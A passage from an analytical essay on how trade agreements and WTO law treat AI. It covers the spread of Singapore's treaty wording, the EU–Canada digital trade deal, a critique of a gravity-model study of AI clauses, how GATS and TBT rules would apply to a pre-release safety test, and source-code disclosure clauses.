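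For AI safety, the index's choice of domains matters more than its scoring. All five domains concern data and infrastructure rather than testing models, reporting incidents or limiting dangerous capabilities, so a treaty could earn all 75 points without mentioning safety. The CPTPP gets 40 points although it predates the first mention of AI in a trade agreement, while DEPA, which has an article on AI, gets 30. The index reasonably measures how firmly countries have bound themselves on matters that AI companies depend on, but it doesn't measure AI governance in the sense that an AI safety institute would use.

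### How Singapore's wording spreads

Eight of the 16 agreements score exactly 40 points. Khorana and Mahate attribute such similarity partly to copying, because governments that often negotiate tend to reuse text that has worked before. They call the countries with the highest and fastest-growing scores "rule-makers" and the rest "rule-takers". But a country's score rises whenever it signs a strong agreement, whoever drafted it. Mexico, for example, gets the same credit for the CPTPP as Japan. The wording of the treaties is therefore better evidence than the scores of where the texts came from.

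Singapore is party to seven of the 16 agreements, more than any other country, and some phrases recur across its treaties. In DEPA, the members want all people and businesses to be able to "participate in, contribute to, and benefit from the digital economy". The same words appear in Singapore's agreement with Britain two years later and in its agreement with the EU.

Some of the wording in Singapore's agreements also appears in agreements between other countries. In the EU–Singapore agreement, standards and conformity assessment have a role "in fostering a well-functioning digital economy". DFAT's *UAECEPA official text chapter 12 digital trade*, the Australian foreign ministry's text of an agreement with the United Arab Emirates, has the identical phrase in its article on the same subject. Australia's earlier agreement with Singapore is a likely link, although officials everywhere read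 each other's treaties and could have found the phrase elsewhere.

Singapore is a small economy that depends on trade, so it benefits when larger partners adopt compatible rules, but it can't force them to. Offering them a finished text early saves them work and gets much of Singapore's preferred language into the treaty.

Partners still change the template's text. Britain is party to all three agreements that name an AI framework, so the idea may well have been British. The EU accepted Singapore's language on digital inclusion but left AI cooperation to a separate partnership. A template seems to spread most easily where it requires least of the parties, and even the agreements in Singapore's network deal with AI in several different ways.

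Countries that join late may get a text written elsewhere. In February 2026 the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, published a template for its member states, the *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary*. The organization's staff first compared the members' national rules, including those on AI, and businesses told them that fragmented rules and uncertainty about compliance were persistent problems. A model text can spare a small trade ministry months of drafting, but it can also spread a weak AI clause to many countries at once. Khorana and Mahate warn that latecomers may lack the power to renegotiate what they sign.

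### The EU–Canada agreement of October 2026

The EU and Canada concluded a digital trade agreement, Canada's first, on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after starting talks. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) values trade in digitally delivered services between the two at €19.8 billion in 2025.

The Commission's description of the Canada-EU digital trade agreement covers data flows, electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, spam, and protection against deceptive sales practices, but not AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) presents the agreement mainly as an easier way for Canadian businesses to sell online in Europe. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists seven areas in which Canada keeps its ability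 to regulate, including privacy, cybersecurity and national security. AI isn't one of them, though Canada could defend many AI rules under those headings.

Neither the EU nor Canada appears to have published the text of their digital trade agreement by early December. Lawyers still have to check it and translators have to put it into all the EU's languages before the Council and the European Parliament can consider it. In August, financial data, the agreement's scope and the protection of source code were still unresolved (Kroet, 2026, *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*). The scope and any source-code clause could affect AI companies even if the agreement doesn't mention AI.

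The EU's agreement with Singapore is the best available guide to what the EU-Canada text may contain. If the EU used the same approach with Canada, AI safety will be one of the permitted reasons for restricting data flows, and cooperation on AI will fall under a separate document. The two sides signed such a document in December 2025, a memorandum on AI standards, regulation, skills and adoption, as Portugal Global's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership* reported. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the wider partnership mostly in terms of competitiveness, innovation and digital sovereignty.

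At the summit that concluded the trade agreement, the EU and Canada also said they would work towards mutual recognition of AI safety assessments, according to Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*. This promise goes further than any AI clause described so far. It would apply to AI the narrow form of mutual recognition that the EU and the United States attempted in 1998. But it was not among the summit's technology announcements that Scott counted as being beyond the proposal stage, which were only the digital trade talks, a competition agreement, and Canada's entry into Europe's supercomputing programme.

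The leaders also said in the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) that they would bring their standards closer through CETA. That could eventually make the promise part of a binding treaty. For now, a Canadian developer can't use the promise to avoid a second assessment in Europe.

### What a useful clause would contain

Governments that wanted a trade agreement to help with AI safety could write an article like this invented one:

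1. Within 60 days, each Party shall name the government body that evaluates frontier models as its contact point for this Article.
2. Each Party shall notify the other at least 90 days before it adopts a rule that requires developers to test AI models, and shall answer questions about the rule within 20 days.
3. Within one year, the contact points shall publish a shared method for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Each Party shall take into account results that the other obtains with that method.
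4. The Parties shall review this Article, including the shared method, every two years.

Every duty in the article has a deadline or an action that an arbitrator could check. The article doesn't require either country to ban a model or copy the other's law, and it leaves the content of the test to the institutes. A government must consider a foreign result but can still reject it. Regulators would find that easier to accept than automatic recognition, given how the American medicines agency resisted endorsing European reports.

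The review date gives both governments a regular chance to replace a test that has become obsolete.

Parts of the article already exist in DEPA and in the EU–Singapore agreement:

| Element | DEPA | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact bodies | One overall contact point per government, and others as the treaty requires | A trade committee runs most of the agreement; AI cooperation is left to the Digital Partnership |
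| Notice of new rules | Duty to notify, "to the extent possible", of measures that may substantially affect another member's interests under the treaty | Duty to exchange information on regulatory matters in digital trade; AI not listed |
| Shared test methods | None; cooperation "may include" mutual recognition | None; the parties "shall endeavour" to use arrangements for recognising test results |
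| Review date | None; the committee can consider amendments | Within three years, for data flows only |

Governments have been fairly willing to bind themselves on procedure. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), members "shall" name a contact point and notify other members, and neither duty is exempt from arbitration. A member must also answer other members' questions about a planned measure. Before mediation, it has 20 days to reply to a written request for information. These duties apply to AI rules just as they do to rules on electronic invoices. A DEPA member that planned compulsory tests for AI models might well have to notify the others, although the words "to the extent possible" give it an excuse not to.

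The contact point is a bigger weakness. DEPA asks each government for one overall contact, who will usually be a trade official. That person can forward a question about a model's hacking ability but probably can't answer it. Naming each country's AI safety institute in the treaty would take no extra resources and would let the people who run the tests write to each other directly.

Neither treaty provides for a shared method of testing AI. ESCAP's staff found that AI articles typically cover cooperation on research, investment, responsible use by business and commercial opportunities. These subjects are closer to industrial policy and don't include testing. That is understandable, because most governments had no AI safety institute when negotiators drafted the first of these clauses. Britain, for example, set up its institute in 2023, after signing all three of its agreements.

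Governments can fill this gap without reopening the older treaties. DEPA and the British agreement with Singapore both allow officials to arrange cooperation through memoranda. Britain and Singapore each have an institute now, and could use a memorandum to agree on a joint test method. The memorandum probably wouldn't be enforceable, but the institutes could start work without waiting for a new trade negotiation.

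## Whether AI-related clauses change trade

Khorana and Mahate scored how firmly governments have bound themselves, but did not measure whether companies traded more afterward. Sisto and van der Marel (2025), two economists at ECIPE, tried to measure this in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (preferential trade agreements, economists' usual name for trade agreements). They linked the deepest binding clauses related to AI with about 13 percent more trade in the sectors that use AI most, and the deepest non-binding clauses with about 12 percent more. If they are right, a promise to cooperate helps exporters nearly as much as an enforceable duty. However, very few of the clauses they counted are about AI.

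### How a gravity model works

Economists usually estimate the effect of a trade agreement with a gravity model, named after Newton's law. In its simplest form, two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart:

trade between A and B = constant × (size of A × size of B) / distance

If A's economy doubles, its trade with B doubles, and if the distance between them doubles, their trade halves. An economist can then check whether countries with an agreement trade more than this formula predicts.

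The modern version replaces size and distance with fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each country and each pair of countries. With the time trend written out, Sisto and van der Marel's equation is:

Xᵢⱼₜ = exp(α₀ + α₁PTAᵢⱼₜ + α₂depthᵢⱼₜ + δᵢₜ + γⱼₜ + θᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼt + controls) × εᵢⱼₜ

Here X is country i's exports to country j in year t in AI-intensive sectors only. PTA is 1 if the two countries share an agreement with at least one relevant clause and 0 otherwise, and depth measures how many such clauses they share. The error term, ε, is whatever the model does not explain.

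For South Korea's exports to Chile, the exporter-year effect, δ, removes anything that changed Korea's exports to everyone in a given year, such as a recession or a new chip factory. The importer-year effect, γ, does the same for Chile's imports. The pair effect, θ, removes whatever stays constant between the two countries, including distance and language, and the pair trend, λ, removes steady growth in their trade. The model therefore attributes a change in trade between Korea and Chile to depth only when it departs from the pair's own trend in a way that the two countries' trade with others can't explain.

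Fixed effects can't remove the effect of a sudden change that affects only one pair of countries. If Korea and Chile cut tariffs in the same treaty that added data clauses, the estimated effect of the clauses may include the effect of the tariff cuts.

### What the authors counted

The clauses come from TAPED, a database of digital provisions in more than 430 trade agreements. Sisto and van der Marel selected 22 types of provision that they considered relevant to AI and found 537 examples in 137 agreements. Sixty percent of the examples were binding. TAPED's coders treat "shall" as binding and "shall endeavour" as non-binding.

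To measure depth, they counted provisions and rescaled the count to run from 0 to 1, separately for binding and non-binding provisions, so a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions counts as much as an article on AI. They also assumed that each additional provision raises trade by the same percentage, but Herman (2024) found in *In Too Deep* that additional types of provision bring diminishing and eventually negative returns.

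Sisto and van der Marel measured AI intensity using a 2021 Eurostat survey of firms in 34 European countries. A sector's AI intensity is the share of its firms that used at least one of seven technologies, such as text mining, image recognition or machine learning. They called a sector AI-intensive if its share was at or above the median, as it was in 11 of 21 sectors. IT and information services had the highest share, at 28 percent, but wood, paper and printing also qualified with only 7 percent.

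### From a coefficient to 13 percent

The coefficient on binding depth is 0.150 and the coefficient on having an agreement at all is −0.026. For an agreement of the greatest depth, the percentage follows in three steps:

1. Add the two coefficients: 0.150 − 0.026 = 0.124.
2. Undo the logarithm: e^0.124 ≈ 1.132.
3. Subtract 1 and multiply by 100, which gives 13.2 percent.

For non-binding depth, the same steps give 0.131 − 0.019 = 0.112, or an increase of about 12 percent. Both figures compare the deepest agreements with no such agreement. An agreement with half the maximum binding depth would raise trade by only about 5 percent, because e^(0.075 − 0.026) ≈ 1.05.

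The estimates are also imprecise. Sisto and van der Marel print 0.053 and 0.074 in brackets beside the two depth coefficients and label them standard errors, but these figures fit the paper's own significance markers only if they are p-values. A p-value of 0.053 means that if binding depth had no effect, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur about 5 percent of the time. The p-values imply a 95 percent range of roughly zero to 35 percent for the effect of full binding depth, and about −1 to 32 percent for non-binding depth. These ranges are too wide to show whether binding and non-binding clauses have similar effects.

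The authors then ran a separate regression for each group of clauses:

| Group | Binding clauses | Coefficient (p-value) | Non-binding clauses | Coefficient (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties | 97 | 0.149 (0.023) | 0 | none |
| Data protection | 84 | 0.197 (0.043) | 106 | 0.106 (0.122) |
| Data flows | 30 | −0.049 (0.379) | 28 | 0.088 (0.067) |
| New data and AI issues | 13 | 0.055 (0.417) | 51 | 0.124 (0.043) |
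| Intellectual property | 100 | 0.071 (0.226) | 28 | −0.045 (0.559) |

Binding clauses seem to matter when they cover duties and data protection, and non-binding ones when they cover data flows and newer subjects. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that governments bind themselves where rules are already settled and use softer language where they aren't. But the same treaties often contain both kinds of clause. For data protection, the correlation between binding and non-binding depth is 0.80, so the coefficient on one may include the other's effect if the regression leaves the other out. When Sisto and van der Marel included both, the coefficient on binding data protection rose from 0.197 to 0.332.

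### The robustness checks

Some of the checks support the result. It changed little when the authors added trade within countries and controls for national data laws, although the evidence for non-binding clauses on new issues weakened slightly. When they used only every fourth year of data, to give firms time to adjust, the coefficients were 0.164 and 0.132, close to the originals. A higher threshold for AI intensity, which excluded wood and paper, real estate and administrative services, also made little difference.

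The most demanding check used all sectors and tested whether deeper agreements raised trade more where more firms used AI. It also controlled for anything that affects all trade between two countries in a given year, such as an across-the-board tariff cut. The coefficients were small, at 0.009 for binding and 0.008 for non-binding depth, but much more precise, with p-values below 0.01. To convert them into percentages, Sisto and van der Marel multiplied by 12.17, the average number of digital trade agreements per country, and reported effects of about 13 and 8.5 percent. That conversion is hard to justify, because the number of treaties a country has signed doesn't measure how deep any one of them is or how much AI a sector uses. The finding that AI-using sectors gained more doesn't depend on the conversion. However, those sectors are also the most digital, and software and telecoms companies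 would benefit from free data flows even if they used no AI.

Sisto and van der Marel ran two checks on timing, and neither supported their headline findings. When they added depth from four years earlier, neither current nor earlier depth was significant. They then added depth from four years in the future as a placebo test, since a clause shouldn't affect trade before it exists. Future binding depth had a coefficient of 0.239 with a p-value of 0.096. They write that they found no effect of future depth, but this result meets the same 10 percent threshold as their headline findings. Companies may have anticipated the agreements, or governments may have signed deeper agreements with partners whose trade was already accelerating, which a pair trend would not remove because it accounts only for steady growth.

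The true effect could also be larger than Sisto and van der Marel estimated, because they didn't correct for another timing problem, which economists call the forbidden comparison. If one pair of countries signed an agreement in 2005 and another in 2015, a standard model partly uses the 2005 pair as the comparison for the 2015 pair, even though the earlier agreement may still be raising trade. *Practical NTM estimation for CGE Modelling using best practice gravity*, a working paper from Britain's trade department (Carr, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), describes this problem and cites a study in which correcting for it raised the estimated effect of an average trade agreement from 18 to 46 percent.

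### How little of it is about AI

Clauses on customs duties, data protection and intellectual property make up 77 percent of the 537 provisions. Only one of the 22 types of provision covers AI itself. It belongs to the group of new issues, which also includes competition policy, electronic procurement and open government data, and makes up 12 percent of the provisions.

The dates make it even less likely that AI clauses caused the increase. The trade data end in 2020, a year after the first trade agreement to mention AI, so such clauses could have covered almost none of the trade in the sample. The survey of AI use dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and measured European firms' use of technologies such as speech recognition. The study can't show whether a promise to cooperate on AI ethics, like those in DEPA and Britain's agreements, affects trade in frontier models.

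Trade is also a poor measure of safety. A ban on duties on electronic transmissions could increase software exports without changing any safety rules. If two countries shared a test for hacking ability, it might keep a dangerous AI system out of both markets, which a gravity model would count only as lost trade.

### Evidence on standards and recognition

Economists know more about clauses meant to align rules for ordinary goods. The OECD's *Trade and Economic Effects of IRC* (international regulatory co-operation) applied a gravity model to 85 agreements, using trade data from 1995 to 2013. Seventeen of the agreements required the parties to recognise each other's conformity assessments for technical rules, and those clauses were associated with about 12.75 percent more trade.

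That figure is close to Sisto and van der Marel's 13 percent, but the OECD calculated it differently. The OECD left out the coefficient on having an agreement, −0.051, because it wasn't statistically significant. Including it, as Sisto and van der Marel's method does, would have given about 7 percent.

The OECD found no significant effect from requiring countries to recognise each other's technical rules (ten agreements) or to harmonise them (twelve agreements). The sample may have been too small, since the coefficients, 0.086 and 0.096, weren't much lower than the 0.120 for recognising assessments. Accepting test results could still plausibly help more. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* reports that EU exporters in a large survey attributed more than 90 percent of their certification problems at least partly to procedures, rather than to difficulty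 in meeting the foreign standard.

Duties to notify partners of new technical rules also increased trade by about 4 percent. DEPA already contains such duties, which are easy for governments to accept.

The gains from recognising assessments were much larger for food than for manufactured goods. For machinery and for optical and medical instruments, which are probably closer to AI, the OECD found no significant effect. It didn't study services, although most companies sell access to a model as a service.

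The OECD's results on legal force conflict with Sisto and van der Marel's. Once the OECD accounted for whether a clause was legally enforceable, merely including it no longer had a significant effect. The evidence was stronger for food-safety rules than for technical ones. The OECD also warned that the effects it measured for its clauses may come from deep commitments elsewhere in the same treaties, and the same may be true of Sisto and van der Marel's. A government shouldn't choose soft wording on AI because it expects that wording to work nearly as well as enforceable wording.

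*No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) studied voluntary standards rather than treaty wording. It compared trade in the affected products before and after standards bodies in different countries adopted the same standard, such as a specification for screw threads. Harmonised standards raised trade in a product by 0.59 percent on average. The effect is small, but standards bodies release so many harmonised standards that together they added 0.30 percentage points a year to global trade growth, five times the contribution of tariff cuts between 1995 and 2014.

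In French customs data, only the largest quarter of exporters gained, by about 1.1 percent. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the upfront cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard, which large firms can spread over more sales. This weakens the argument that common AI rules would mainly help small companies, although a compulsory AI law may impose costs differently from a voluntary standard for screws.

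An agreement can reduce exports from countries outside it. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that when a region harmonised its standards, excluded developing countries exported less to it. Mutual recognition promoted trade more evenly unless it came with restrictive rules on where a product was made. Few of the poorest countries have signed agreements with AI clauses, so these findings are a reason to prefer recognition that companies from non-member countries can also use.

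### Measuring convergence directly

To learn whether a clause brings countries' AI rules closer together, researchers would have to measure the rules. They could list, for example, 40 possible duties for AI developers, such as reporting serious incidents or testing models for hacking ability, and record which ones each country imposes each year. Schmidt and Steingress did something similar with the adoption dates of standards.

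Suppose countries A and B share 16 of the 40 duties (40 percent) when they sign an agreement with an AI clause, and 24 (60 percent) four years later. If the overlap between similar pairs of countries without such a clause rose from 40 to 55 percent over the same years, the clause accounts for at most 5 points of the 20-point increase. The other 15 points probably came from something that affected all the countries, such as pressure to copy the EU.

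The researchers would also need to record how strict each duty is, because two countries can converge by weakening their rules. They would have to check practice separately, by asking whether the two countries' institutes get the same result from the same model and whether each government accepts the other's audits. To address the problem Sisto and van der Marel faced, the researchers should begin scoring several years before an agreement takes effect to see whether the two sides were already converging.

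Only about 17 agreements mention AI, and their members often had similar views beforehand, so a statistical study would be difficult for some years. Case studies could start now. For example, researchers still have time to score the EU's and Canada's rules before their digital trade agreement takes effect or either side recognises the other's AI safety assessments.

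## What trade law allows and forbids

Few trade agreements mention AI, but World Trade Organization (WTO) law already limits how the WTO's 166 members may regulate foreign products and services. Most of that law dates from 1994. It restricts how a government may treat foreign suppliers while pursuing safety, but it doesn't set how safe a model must be.

### Rules for products

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers compulsory product rules, voluntary standards and conformity assessment. Governments may choose their own level of protection but must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

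Article 2.4 requires a government to base a compulsory rule on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows such a standard and serves a listed aim, such as health or national security, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other governments can try to prove otherwise.

Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 31 standards published by the main international committee on AI standards and 36 in preparation. But the standards leave so much to national law that Azevedo doubts whether anyone can say which AI laws are "in accordance with" them.

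A test method agreed by the Network of AI safety institutes probably wouldn't count as an international standard under the TBT Agreement, which defines an international body as one open to all WTO members. In a dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, interpreted "open" to mean that any member that asks to join is automatically invited. The Network is a small group of governments. Its institutes could instead submit their method to a standards body open to all WTO members.

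Article 2.7, on equivalence, only requires a government to give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's different rule, and only if the government is satisfied that the foreign rule meets the aims of its own. A regulator that studied a request and refused it with reasons would probably have complied.

Article 6.1, on foreign test results, is stronger. Governments must accept them "whenever possible", even when the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. They can first check that the foreign laboratory is competent. The importing regulator must consider the results, but it still judges whether they are equivalent, as the American drug agency did with European inspectors.

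Two less prominent provisions suit AI well. If a supplier changes a product after testing, Article 5.2.7 limits the new test to what is needed to show that the product still complies. A regulator would therefore need a reason to repeat a whole evaluation after a minor model update. Under Article 2.8, governments should base rules on a product's performance rather than its design, wherever appropriate. A limit on what a model can do fits this provision better than a threshold based on the computing power used to train it.

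Governments must also give notice of draft rules that may significantly affect trade and don't follow an international standard. They must do this while they can still change the draft, and must take other members' comments into account. If a safety or security problem is urgent, they can adopt the rule first and give notice immediately afterwards. Under Article 3, the US federal government must also give notice of the states' product rules and is responsible for them.

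The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. China objected the following March that the definition of an AI system was too broad, and later questioned the conformity assessments and the size of the fines. The EU replied that it had based its definition on the OECD's and modelled the fines on those in its privacy law. Azevedo found such exchanges superficial. Governments that settle a concern privately don't have to publish the outcome.

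They do use the procedure, though it's hard to say how often. Azevedo's hand count found 51 formal concerns about digital products of all kinds by July 2024. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led e-commerce partnership, the WTO's 2025 *World Trade Report* put the number of concerns focused on AI at 80. The two counts probably used different definitions.

### Is an AI model a good or a service?

The TBT Agreement excludes services. AI inside a car or a robot is part of a good, while a model that a company runs on its own servers looks much more like a service. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, gives car navigation as an example that is harder to classify, because a driver can buy it as a device or as a phone app. A model that users download and run themselves is hard to classify for the same reason.

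Governments haven't been consistent about whether AI falls under the trade rules for goods or for services. The EU has sided with countries that would apply the services rules even when a supplier could deliver the same product in physical form, yet it notified the AI Act under the agreement on goods. Kenya filed its AI code of practice under electrical machinery. According to IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*, the WTO programme meant to settle the question was still under negotiation after 25 years.

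Even if a model is a good, some AI rules may fall outside the TBT Agreement. The Appellate Body classes a measure as a compulsory product rule if it is mandatory, covers an identifiable product and sets out that product's characteristics. A ceiling on a model's hacking ability could meet all three conditions. A duty to maintain a risk-management system may not, because it describes the company more than the model. In a 2014 case on seal products, the Appellate Body said that rules on production methods need a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics, but it declined to say exactly how close that connection must be.

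If a model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Its strongest duties bind a government only in the sectors it has listed. Of the WTO's 141 lists, 84 include some computer services and 53 cover the whole sector.

| Issue | Goods (TBT Agreement) | Services (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment with local firms | All products | Listed sectors only |
| International standards | Governments must normally use them | A panel takes them into account when it judges certain rules |
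| Foreign certificates | Governments must accept them whenever possible, if satisfied | Governments may recognise them, but must let other countries seek a similar deal |
| New rules | Notice at the draft stage | A report at least once a year, for listed sectors |
| National security | An ordinary legitimate aim | A separate exception, mostly for wars and emergencies |

The GATS is therefore weaker on nearly everything that would help align AI rules. Extra rules on services, in force since February 2024, partly close the gap. They provide for governments to publish draft regulations and invite comments, but only 72 governments have adopted them.

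The rule on certificates in the table could apply to the EU and Canada, which plan to recognise each other's AI safety assessments. If those assessments count as certificates for service suppliers, both would have to give other interested countries a chance to negotiate a comparable arrangement.

### A safety test before release

Suppose country A requires every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to pass a six-week evaluation before release. A's institute tests whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a regulator blocks any model that exceeds a set limit. A has listed computer services without conditions in its GATS schedule. Country B, home to a developer whose model is waiting for approval, brings a case under the GATS.

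B might first argue that A has limited the number of suppliers, which Article XVI forbids in a listed sector. In 2005, the Appellate Body treated American bans on online gambling as a quota of zero in a case brought by Antigua. Sekine thinks the EU's AI Act could conflict with the same article when it keeps a service off the market. A's rule is easier to defend because any number of developers can enter if their models pass. A complete ban on some type of AI would look more like the gambling bans.

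**Discrimination.** The rule applies to all developers, but B could show that it puts foreign ones at a disadvantage in practice. If A's only large developer had trained its best model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and that model was as good at hacking as B's, A would have to justify setting the threshold there. The United States lost a similar case over goods in 2012 because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which were mostly American. A would have a stronger defense if it also tested smaller models that showed dangerous abilities.

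B would also have to show that the two developers offer "like" services. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI's effect on the concept of likeness among the reasons the reach of the GATS is uncertain. Two chatbots may compete for the same customers even though only one can help build a weapon.

Article VI restricts technical standards that are more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of a service. Sekine thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could count as such standards, and A's test limits might too. But B would also have to show that nobody could reasonably have expected the rule when A made its commitments, which should be easy if A made them in 1994.

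Necessity comes up again if B proves a breach and A relies on an exception. WTO judges then weigh the importance of A's aim, how much the rule contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether A could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. B might suggest three:

- A could test the model after release. A can answer that people may already have misused it by then, and that nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded.
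- A could finish in two weeks. The answer depends on what the other four weeks add. If they have never changed a result, A will find them hard to justify.
- A could accept results from B's institute. This is B's best argument if the two institutes have tested the same models in the past and reached the same conclusions. If their results differed, A has a good reason to run its own test.

Preventing mass casualties is about as important as an aim can be, so the argument would mostly be about whether the test works. A would need evidence that the test finds dangerous models and that blocking them reduces the danger. If people in A could easily download an equally dangerous model elsewhere, a panel might doubt that blocking reduces the danger.

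Article XIV of the GATS allows measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, or to enforce other laws, including safety laws, that comply with the GATS. The public-order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons fits these exceptions well. A rule about chatbots' political opinions would fit less well, although WTO panels have given governments some freedom to define their own public morals. A country must also apply its rule even-handedly, so it couldn't waive the test for a friendly country whose models were just as risky.

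**National security.** The best-known part of this exception covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case about Russian transit restrictions, a panel held that ordinary political or economic differences were not enough to count as an emergency. Sekine concludes that the EU couldn't use this part to defend the AI Act in peacetime, but notes that a later panel read "emergency" somewhat more broadly. Other parts cover supplies for the military and duties under the UN Charter, and neither fits a test for commercial models.

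If a panel instead treated the model as a good, A could cite national security as an ordinary aim of its rule under the TBT Agreement, even without an emergency. A would still have to show that the rule was no more restrictive than necessary. The agreement's duty to accept foreign test results whenever possible would strengthen B's last suggestion.

A would probably win under either agreement if it tested domestic and foreign models alike, published its reasons and seriously considered B's results. It is most likely to lose if its threshold happens to exempt its own companies or if it refuses to consider any foreign test.

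### Source-code clauses

The source-code clauses in newer trade agreements add a restriction that WTO law doesn't contain. They protect the text programmers write to create software. Their wording varies, as three agreements show.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. It covers only mass-market software and leaves out software for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, drops both limits and also protects algorithms "expressed in that source code". Article 207 of the EU's trade agreement with Britain, which has applied since 2021, bars governments from requiring access even when it isn't a condition of sale.

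The exceptions matter most to an institute that wants to examine a model:

| | CPTPP | US–Mexico–Canada | EU–Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main exceptions for public bodies | Regulators may order changes to code, but the clause has no exception for inspecting it | Regulators and courts may obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public safety of users online |
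| Investigation of one model after an incident | Probably allowed, if the right to sell doesn't depend on handing over code | Allowed, if a regulator or court asks | Allowed for those bodies |
| Routine testing that requires code before release | Barred for mass-market software, unless a general exception applies | Doubtful | Allowed only if it falls under online safety or a general exception |

The doubt about the US–Mexico–Canada agreement comes from the word "specific" in its exception. An institute that examines one named model before release could claim to be carrying out a specific examination, but a standing order for every developer to hand over its code would be much harder to describe that way. The exception also refers to a "regulatory body", and most AI safety institutes aren't regulators. A government could solve this by having its regulator request the code and pass it to the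 institute under confidentiality rules.

The EU–Britain agreement's provision on certification is the closest of these terms to routine testing. It confirms that a government can rely on the general and security exceptions when it demands code as part of a certification procedure. The government would then face the same necessity test as country A. The security exception in the CPTPP and the US–Mexico–Canada agreement is far broader than the one in the GATS, because it covers whatever a government itself considers necessary for its essential security interests. That would probably protect tests for hacking or weapons, but it's a poor basis for checking whether a hiring system is biased.

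None of these clauses affects a developer that hands over its code voluntarily, as developers can when they work with the American and British institutes. Many evaluations don't need source code. Testers can prompt a model through the same sort of interface customers use and count how often it produces a working cyberattack.

Code matters more when testers want to know how a developer trained a model or whether its safeguards can be switched off. They may also want the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine its behaviour. The three clauses don't mention weights. Weights aren't source code in the usual sense, because programmers don't write them, but a developer might argue that they are part of a protected algorithm.

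Critics fear that the clauses will deter regulators from looking inside AI systems. A small country's regulator may be unsure whether its request counts as a "specific examination" and decide not to risk a trade dispute with a large partner. Officials would then have to wait for harm before looking for its cause. Critics worry particularly about bias. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against New Zealand's government, found that the CPTPP's source-code clause breached the country's founding treaty. Māori technology experts had argued that algorithms and training data could contain biased assumptions.

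Defenders reply that the clauses stop governments from using market access to extract trade secrets, which officials could leak or pass to a local competitor. Even if officials are careful, each extra copy of the code could be stolen. China made a similar argument at the WTO in 2022, when it asked the EU to remove market authorities' access to source code from the draft AI Act. The EU kept the power, replying that access was necessary to check high-risk systems and that authorities would need to give reasons for a request. The final Act allows access to a high-risk system's code only when other ways of checking it have failed or aren't enough, and lets the AI Office request the source code of general-purpose models.

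The defenders are right about forced disclosure, but trade agreements should still clearly allow routine safety tests. Negotiators could protect both interests by adding a sentence like this invented example: "Nothing in this Article prevents a body designated by a Party from requiring access to source code, algorithms or model weights to evaluate the safety of an AI model, before or after its release, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure." The safeguards could include inspection on the developer's premises, so that no copy leaves the building.

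Governments have become more cautious about these clauses. The United States, once their main promoter, withdrew its support for them in the WTO's e-commerce talks in 2023 to leave room for domestic regulation. The text negotiators settled in July 2024 leaves source code out because, as Azevedo notes, agreement was too difficult. But existing clauses still bind the countries that signed them. One is in the 2019 US–Japan digital trade agreement, which *Digital Economy Agreements* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer, 2025) counts as the first digital economy agreement. The clause is much like the one in the US–Mexico–Canada agreement and would apply if Japan ever demanded code from OpenAI or Anthropic.

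### Questions without a ruling

No trade tribunal appears to have ruled on an AI safety rule, and a ruling may not come soon, because governments rarely take disputes over product rules that far. By mid-2024, WTO members had sent more than 53,000 notifications under the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement and raised 828 concerns, but according to Azevedo only 11 disputes had led to rulings under it.

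A WTO ruling might not settle a dispute, because a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States had refused to approve new judges, which left the body with too few. The EU, China, Japan and some others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't.

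Some disputes could go to tribunals under other treaties, such as DEPA. Burri and colleagues explain that a protocol that took effect in March 2024 removed DEPA's exemptions from arbitration. A member that blocked data transfers on AI safety grounds might therefore now have to defend itself before a panel.

Lawyers can say which arguments each side would use, but not how much weight a panel would give to a catastrophe that has never happened. They also can't predict whether a government would sue. It might threaten tariffs instead, as the United States has done over other countries' digital rules.

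A regulator can still prepare for a challenge by notifying its draft early, keeping evidence that its tests find real dangers, and recording why it accepted or rejected another country's results. To give good reasons, it will first have to compare the two countries' requirements line by line.

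## How one country's AI code is matched to another's

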